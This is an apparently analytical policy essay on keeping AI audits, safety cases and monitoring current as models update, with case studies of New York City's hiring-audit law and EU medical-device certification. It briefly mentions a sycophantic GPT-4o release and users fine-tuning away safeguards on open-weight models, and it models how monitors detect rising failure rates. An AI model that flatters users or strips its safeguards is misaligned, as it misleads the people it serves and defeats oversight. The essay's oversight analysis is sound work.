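| Governance and safety culture | Deep review at regular intervals | "The safety committee can stop a release" lapses if the company dissolves the committee |
| Major changes, such as new releases and serious incidents | After each event | "The model gives no serious help with growing viruses" lapses when a new version comes out |
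| Fast-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the API and the system's settings | Continuously, by software | "Customers get the version we tested" lapses when the hash changes |

The scheme saves effort because nobody has to interview the safety committee again for each new model version. But the parts of a company that usually change slowly can change suddenly. A new chief executive or the departure of half the safety team should trigger an immediate review, even if the next regular one is a year away.

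Somebody also has to notice that an assumption has failed. Outsiders can detect some unannounced updates with little effort, but only the company knows about many changes to its instructions, filters or staff. A company that wants to keep a favourable finding has little reason to disclose that the finding has lapsed, so the duty to tell the auditor needs a penalty for non-compliance.

When a finding lapses, nobody currently knows whether the system is safe. deVadoss proposes making a lapse count in court. The company would file a record stating when its claim expires and what it will use instead of the AI system. If the company kept the system running after the expiry date or after an alarm, it would breach a duty it had itself put on file, and an injured person would not have to prove that the company had acted unreasonably. Similarly, a standard airworthiness certificate in the United States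 remains valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as required.

Letting test findings lapse at every trivial change could be harsh on companies. A short period for rerunning the relevant tests, say a week, would avoid punishing them for security fixes, though a week would be too long after a serious incident.

### Keeping a safety case current

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a safety case mostly stays valid until the next design change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI systems, which have some abilities that developers discover only after training.

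A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the hiring tool, one claim might be that it shortlists equally qualified Polish and native speakers at similar rates. The evidence would be January's test results. The argument would explain why those results support the claim, for example because the test applications resembled real ones and the gap was under two percentage points.

If the firm records the version and conditions that each piece of evidence applies to, software can trace the effects of a change. When the firm replaces the language model, for example, January's results are outdated and no longer support the claim, but the evidence that recruiters can override the tool still stands. The firm, an auditor and a regulator can all see which tests to repeat.

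Lee and colleagues propose three tools for this. One would help developers build the case and would add test and monitoring results to it. Another would let government bodies or accredited third parties check that the case is complete and that the safeguards still work. The third, a registry, would store the approved versions so that overseers could track changes between them.

Software can update the figures in a safety case, but a person has to judge whether its argument still makes sense. When warehouse workers began applying through the tool, January's results were still accurate for the applications tested, but those applications no longer resembled the real ones. A safety case also can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to write a claim about, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues point out that a firm that rents its model can't freeze the configuration its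 safety case describes.

### How long a monitor takes to notice

A monitor has to distinguish a real rise in failures from bad luck. A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. If τ is the highest acceptable failure rate and q is the higher rate the monitor looks for, it multiplies the score by

q/τ after each failure, and (1 − q)/(1 − τ) after each success.

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is at or below τ, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the monitor runs.

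Suppose the limit is 5% and the failure rate jumps to 20%. If the monitor is tuned to exactly that rate, each failure multiplies the score by 4 and each success by 0.84, so the score reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after roughly 21 cases. If the rate rises only to 8%, and the monitor is tuned to 8%, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.97, and an alarm takes roughly 370 cases because each case provides much less evidence of a small change.

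Real monitors are slower because the new failure rate and the moment of the change are unknown. deVadoss simulated 2,000 runs of 2,000 cases each, in which a system failed on 2% of the first 1,000 cases and then got worse. When the failure rate jumped to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, on average 55 cases after the change. When the rate rose to 8%, it raised an alarm in only 45% of runs, on average 490 cases after the change. Each run ended 1,000 cases after the change, so the monitor would presumably have caught more of the smaller rises in longer runs.

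An employer that receives 20,000 applications a month would process 490 in less than a day, while one that receives 50 a month would need almost ten months. If the fault affected only a group that makes up 1% of applicants, detecting even the large jump would take about 5,500 applications, because about 55 would have to come from that group.

The simulation also assumes that the monitor immediately receives a correct record of every failure. Nobody routinely checks a hiring tool's decisions, so the firm would have to pay people to do it. If they checked one application in ten, each delay would be about ten times as long.

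### When withdrawal makes things worse

When a company withdraws an AI system, people or another system must do its work. If the hiring firm can't restore an earlier version, recruiters have to read 20,000 applications a month. That may take them weeks, and they have biases of their own.

deVadoss gives a simple condition for when withdrawal is worthwhile. Let p be the AI system's failure rate after the fault, r the failure rate of the human or older system that replaces it, and f the extra cost of the replacement per case, measured against the harm of one failure. Withdrawal reduces the total loss only if

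f < p − r

Suppose each failure does €100 of harm and the AI system now fails on 20% of cases, so the average harm is €20 per case. If people replacing the system would fail on 1% of cases and cost an extra €15 per case, the total would be €16, and withdrawal would be worthwhile. If they would cost an extra €20, the total would be €21, and it would be cheaper to keep the faulty system until somebody repairs it.

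The simulation shows the same pattern. The table gives the total loss per run, counting each failure as one unit.

| Failure rate after the fault | Extra cost of the replacement per case | Loss if the system stays in use | Loss if an alarm leads to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 220 | 182 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 220 | 229 |
| 8% | 0.06 | 100 | 98 |
| 8% | 0.15 | 100 | 119 |

Withdrawal reduced the number of failures in every row, from 220 to 41 after the large jump and from 100 to 84 after the smaller rise. A regulator that counted only incidents would see an improvement each time, even where the total loss went up. deVadoss wants incident reports to include the amount and cost of the replacement work. That would be useful in a hospital, where nurses who take over from a faulty alarm have less time for their other work.

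The calculation requires a price for every failure, which is hard to defend when the failure is a death. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a framework in which a company can put a price on a mistaken refund but sets a maximum probability for a severe clinical error. The company rules out every arrangement that exceeds such a limit, then chooses the one with the best balance of benefits and costs from the rest. Any replacement for a withdrawn system has to meet the limit too. If nurses working alone would miss more emergencies than a faulty alarm does, the hospital should probably keep the alarm and add staff.

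A company can also withdraw part of a system. Abbas and colleagues describe a customer-service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but needs a separate check before issuing the refund. If the hiring firm found a fault in its tool's automatic rejections, it could switch those off and keep using the tool to summarise CVs. Recruiters would have more work, but much less than if they lost the whole tool.

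### Approve first or correct later?

A government could stop requiring approval before release and rely on monitoring and on liability, the duty to pay for harm. Users would then get improvements without waiting for a tester. Monitoring covers the cases a system actually receives, including those that the designers of a pre-release test did not expect. Liability also gives a company a reason to test its updates properly.

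The economist Steven Shavell set out the main considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which deVadoss cites. Liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and it costs little to run when accidents are rare. But it works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when injured people are unlikely to sue.

Liability alone is a poor fit for hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely find out that a tool treated them unfairly. It is also a poor fit for the catastrophes covered by the Illinois law, because even a very rich developer might be unable to compensate everyone, and money can't restore a life. It suits coding assistants better, because their customers soon notice broken programs, can usually repair them and can afford lawyers.

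Monitoring also detects a problem only after failures occur. In deVadoss's simulation, the alarm came after about 11 failures for the large jump and about 39 for the smaller rise. That many failures may be tolerable when each is a badly ranked application that a recruiter can recheck, but would be unacceptable if each were a missed cardiac arrest. Monitoring would also be useless against a single disaster with no earlier, smaller failures to learn from.

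Approval before release is therefore worth the delay where a failure would be irreversible or hard to see. Where people notice failures quickly and companies can fix them, most updates could be released first and checked afterwards. deVadoss would combine the two approaches by having a court later judge the company against the record from the first assessment. This would also help companies, because they would know in advance what a court expected.

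### What nobody can recall

A developer can correct a system after release only if it still controls the system. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o for all its users in about a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting companies to do the same, but it can't delete or repair the copies on other people's computers, or find out what they are used for.

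EU law partly reflects this. The July 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Under its preamble, providers should act when users get round their safeguards, but their measures need only be reasonable given how they released the system, for example as open source.

Oversight of models with downloadable weights therefore has to rely mainly on the test before release. That test should cover what the model can do without its safeguards, since users can remove many of them by fine-tuning. Monitoring is still worthwhile, because developers can learn from it what to leave out of the next model, and hosting companies can block a model that proves dangerous. Developers who never meant to publish their weights face the same problem if the weights are stolen.

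Some effects of a closed system are also permanent. Withdrawing a model doesn't take back working instructions for a weapon or private data that it has already revealed. Wrongful rejections of job applicants can sometimes be reversed. The hiring firm can use its logs to find the people whose certificates the tool misread and ask the employer to reconsider them, but somebody else may have the job by then.

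## Whether testing has kept pace so far

Testing keeps pace only if tests are short compared with the gaps between updates. Otherwise, the results describe a version that is no longer in use. New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's rules on medical devices give some evidence of what happens when governments require outside checks. Slow testing explains only some of the problems with these two mandates.

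### How long each step takes

In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Developers also make smaller changes between releases, such as DeepSeek's successive versions under one alias and Anthropic's changes to Claude Code.

It is harder to find out how long outside evaluators have with a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, and that developers can influence the timing of an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) explains that a good evaluation may be slow because repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power and requires a nearly identical version of the model. Assessors therefore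 tend to repeat only the tests whose results look surprising or fall close to a danger threshold.

Records are much better for medical devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), funded by the European Commission, surveyed every notified body designated for such devices.

| What is timed | From | To | Duration |
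|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between major models, 2025 | One release | The next in the same line | About 1 to 4 months |
| Outside evaluation of a frontier model | Access to the model | Release | Rarely published |
| New EU certificates for a medical device and its maker's quality system | Signed contract | Certificates | 13 to 18 months at 51% of notified bodies, 19 to 24 months at 31% |
| Change to a certified medical device | Complete file | Updated certificate | At most 140 days under new rules, not counting interruptions |
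| First European standard for high-risk AI | Commission's request | Official Journal | Almost three and a half years |

Testing takes up only part of the time needed to get a medical device certificate. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises an earlier round of the survey, the manufacturer has the file for 58% of the process on average and the notified body has it for 42%. In a 15-month process, the notified body would have the file for a little over six months.

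An AI update is also more like a change to a device that already has a certificate than like a first certification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets time limits for handling such changes. The notified body gets 30 days to decide whether the change needs further assessment, 90 days to carry out the assessment and 20 days to update the certificate. It can pause the count up to five times during the first two stages while it waits for the manufacturer to answer questions or fix problems. The limits apply to contracts signed from 25 February 2027. Even without pauses, a change that used all 140 days would take longer than any of the gaps between the Anthropic and OpenAI models above.

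### How often the live version has been tested

A simple model shows how much these durations matter. It is an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any real developer. Suppose that updates arrive at random at an average rate r, that each goes live at once, and that a test of length T begins the same day. The version in use then has a completed test only if no update has arrived during the last T days. On average, rT updates arrive in a period of that length, and the probability that none does is

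e^(−rT)

where e is about 2.718. With one update every 30 days on average and a 30-day test, rT is 1, so the live version has a completed test about 37% of the time.

| Average gap between updates | 5-day test | 30-day test | 90-day test | 140-day test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 49% | 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 30 days | 85% | 37% | 5% | 1% |
| 90 days | 95% | 72% | 37% | 21% |
| 365 days | 99% | 92% | 78% | 68% |

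A 90-day test is tolerable for a product that changes once a year but nearly useless for one that changes every month. If a product changes weekly, people use an untested version about half the time, even when the test takes only five days.

The model overstates how well testing keeps pace by assuming that a tester is always free and that every version passes. But it treats old results as worthless after any update, when much of the earlier evidence may still hold, and this has the opposite effect. The result also depends on updates arriving at random times. If they came exactly every 30 days, a 30-day test would always finish just as the next version replaced the one tested.

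A law could instead make providers hold back every update until its test is complete. People would then always use a tested version, but it would be behind the newest one by the length of the test. With monthly updates and a 90-day test, about three finished updates would be waiting at any time. Suppose one of them corrects a fault that makes a hiring tool misrank 2% of applicants, and an employer receives 20,000 applications a month. During the 90-day wait, the tool would misrank about 1,200 more applicants.

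This calculation also assumes that several tests can run at once. A tester who could handle only one at a time would finish about four a year while twelve updates arrived. The provider would have to combine updates, so each test would cover a larger change, and a fault in one part would delay all the others. A sensible version of the rule would let a provider go back to an earlier tested version immediately, and release urgent repairs first and test them afterwards.

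### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use covered software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

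The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the share of that group the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of unequal impact. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the figure.

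The ratio doesn't measure whether a tool is useful for hiring. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would be useless, but it would usually score close to 1 in a large sample. The audits also don't have to cover age or disability.

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched company websites and profiles on two job sites for information about 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

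The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

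The sample leaned towards employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, where the students were enrolled. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. But a wider search probably wouldn't have changed the result much. Gerchick and colleagues searched repeatedly until early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

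The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it as evidence. Wright and colleagues put an employer's maximum fine for non-compliance at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

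Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, which is well above four-fifths. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If the tool selected 20 men and rejected 30 women from that group, the true ratio would be 0.59. This is the worst case, but an auditor who ignores these applicants can't rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that, allowing for missing data, many of the audited tools could fall below four-fifths.

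Researchers also noticed employers and auditors posting each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to follow tools from year to year, and a public archive would fix it.

### Why so few audits appeared

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years and judged enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

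The department had written a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

Speed had little to do with these failures. Most of the employers in the study had published no audit at all, so nobody could check whether theirs was up to date. A yearly audit is still slow for software that changes every month, since a tool could go through a dozen versions between audits. The rules were also slow to write, with the city passing the law in late 2021 and publishing the final rules in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment and two postponements.

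The main causes were the law's scope and employers' incentives, and weak enforcement made both worse. Employers could decide that the law didn't cover them, those with bad results had good reason to hide them, and the city was unlikely to notice either. Faster audits would have helped less than the changes Wright and colleagues propose. They recommend covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also suggest a shared repository for audits and a minimum acceptable ratio.

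The law did have some effect. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether the human recruiters who took over were fairer, because the law doesn't require employers to measure that.

The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because providers decide whether their own systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. They must still register the systems they exempt.

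### Europe's medical device certificates

Makers of medical devices had much less room to avoid assessment. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a notified body's certificate for most devices that pose more than a low risk. It also required new certificates for many devices already on sale under older rules, so notified bodies had to assess years of existing products as well as new ones.

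The notified bodies that assess medical devices in the EU could not keep up at first. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that the association's members had received 4,666 applications by the end of 2021 and issued 892 certificates. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* describes prolonged pressure on notified bodies to do more assessments than their resources allowed. In March 2023 the EU extended the May 2024 deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the others, provided that their makers met certain conditions.

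Capacity then grew. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 39 notified bodies in March 2023 and 53 in February 2026. Over the same period, the total number of certificates issued under the regulation rose from about 3,000 to 18,010, and applications rose from about 11,000 to 32,898.

The difference of almost 15,000 between applications and certificates is an imprecise measure of the backlog, because it includes applications that notified bodies refused or makers withdrew, and because one application can lead to several certificates. Nearly 30% of all applications (9,724) were for changes to devices that already had certificates, and these devices change much less often than AI systems do.

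By late 2025, a shortage of testers no longer obviously explained delays. In a survey that December by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 48 of the 52 bodies designated under the regulation were accepting new clients, and 48 reported that manufacturers had asked to postpone submitting their technical files. Two months later, only 14 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Bodies cited incomplete files 131 times as a reason for refusing applications, and a lack of resources 30 times.

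Notified bodies supplied these figures, and they have an obvious interest in blaming their clients. A file may also be incomplete because the rules are unclear or because each body wants something different. In its new regulation, the Commission acknowledges inconsistent interpretations and timelines that often lack a clear rationale. Still, hiring more testers would not reduce the months a file spends with the manufacturer.

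Speed and capacity were the original problems here, and scope made them worse because so many existing products needed new certificates in a short period. The longer deadlines then weakened the incentive to finish, since a company that has seen one deadline move may reasonably wait to see whether the next one does. At the end of 2025, 22 of the 52 bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to. The extension was probably still right, because hospitals might have lost useful equipment if the EU had kept to the original date.

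The AI Act's grace period for existing systems should prevent part of this rush, but people will keep using some systems that nobody has assessed under the new rules.

### What testing costs small firms

The fee for a test depends more on the system than on the size of the company that made it. Suppose an outside assessment costs €30,000 and a provider needs four a year. The annual total of €120,000 is 12% of revenue for a firm with sales of €1 million, but 0.012% for one with sales of €1 billion. The small firm might respond by updating less often, even when an update would make its product safer.

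Among the notified bodies' medical-device clients whose size is known, 90% are small or medium-sized firms, so the delays fall largely on companies that may have only one or two products to sell while they wait. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies had cut their product ranges to cope with the complex rules. Some of the dropped products may have been poor, and a count of companies doesn't show how many patients lost a product they needed.

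The Commission's new regulation is meant to make costs more predictable. A notified body will have to give an itemised estimate and warn the manufacturer before costs rise more than 10% above it. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report on how long its assessments take and their median cost, so that small companies can compare testers. At the end of 2025, only 17 of 53 notified bodies had a system that could produce data on timing, and 16 had one for costs.

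Small firms seem to want much the same for AI. Niestadt reports that when the Commission asked for views on simplifying its digital rules, small firms requested support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than changes to the law. The association SME United argued that they need standards and official guidance before the high-risk rules apply. Small firms are less able than large ones to pay lawyers to guess what an unwritten standard will require, or to absorb the cost of a wrong guess.

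New York City lets employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data for an audit, as long as each contributes its own. This makes an audit affordable for an employer with few applicants, but a good average across all the employers may hide a bad result at one.

### Can mandates work for systems that change quickly?

A critic of compulsory testing can make a strong case from this record. New York City took well over a year to write rules for one simple ratio, and few employers then published it. The EU has had to postpone deadlines for medical devices, and also for high-risk AI because standards and testing bodies were late. Large companies can absorb the fees and uncertainty more easily than small ones. If the 140-day limit for changing a medical device applied to an AI product with monthly updates, the live version would have a completed test about 1% of the time.

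The same record gives some grounds for optimism. Once there were more notified bodies and they had experience with the rules, they issued about 15,000 certificates in three years. New York City's worst problems came from avoidable choices by its legislators. Its law requires the same yearly audit however much a tool has changed. Under the EU's device rules, the notified body first decides whether a change needs further assessment, and a regime for AI could do the same.

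The earlier model gives an idea of how much that could help. Suppose again that updates arrive every 30 days on average, but only one in ten needs a 90-day assessment, while the others need an automated test that takes five days. The share of the time when every change in the live version has passed its required test is

e^(−(0.1 × 90/30 + 0.9 × 5/30)) = e^(−0.45)

or about 64%, compared with 5% if every update needed the long assessment. If more testers or better methods cut the long assessment to 30 days, the share would rise to 78%. Providers could also hold back just the one update in ten that needs a full assessment, which would delay far fewer improvements than holding back everything.

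Tiered duties with well-staffed testers therefore look workable on paper for products with a narrow purpose, such as hiring tools. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, where almost any major release might need the long assessment and few organisations can carry it out. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without lowering quality, but the bodies that assess medical devices needed several years to expand, even though they were hiring from an established profession.

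The calculation also depends on updates being classified correctly. A provider that can call a large change a small one gets a five-day test instead of a 90-day one, much as an employer in New York City can avoid an audit by deciding that its software only assists a human. An outside body could check a random sample of the updates that providers classed as minor, rather than approve every classification. For any update that turned out not to be minor, it could require the full assessment and impose a penalty.
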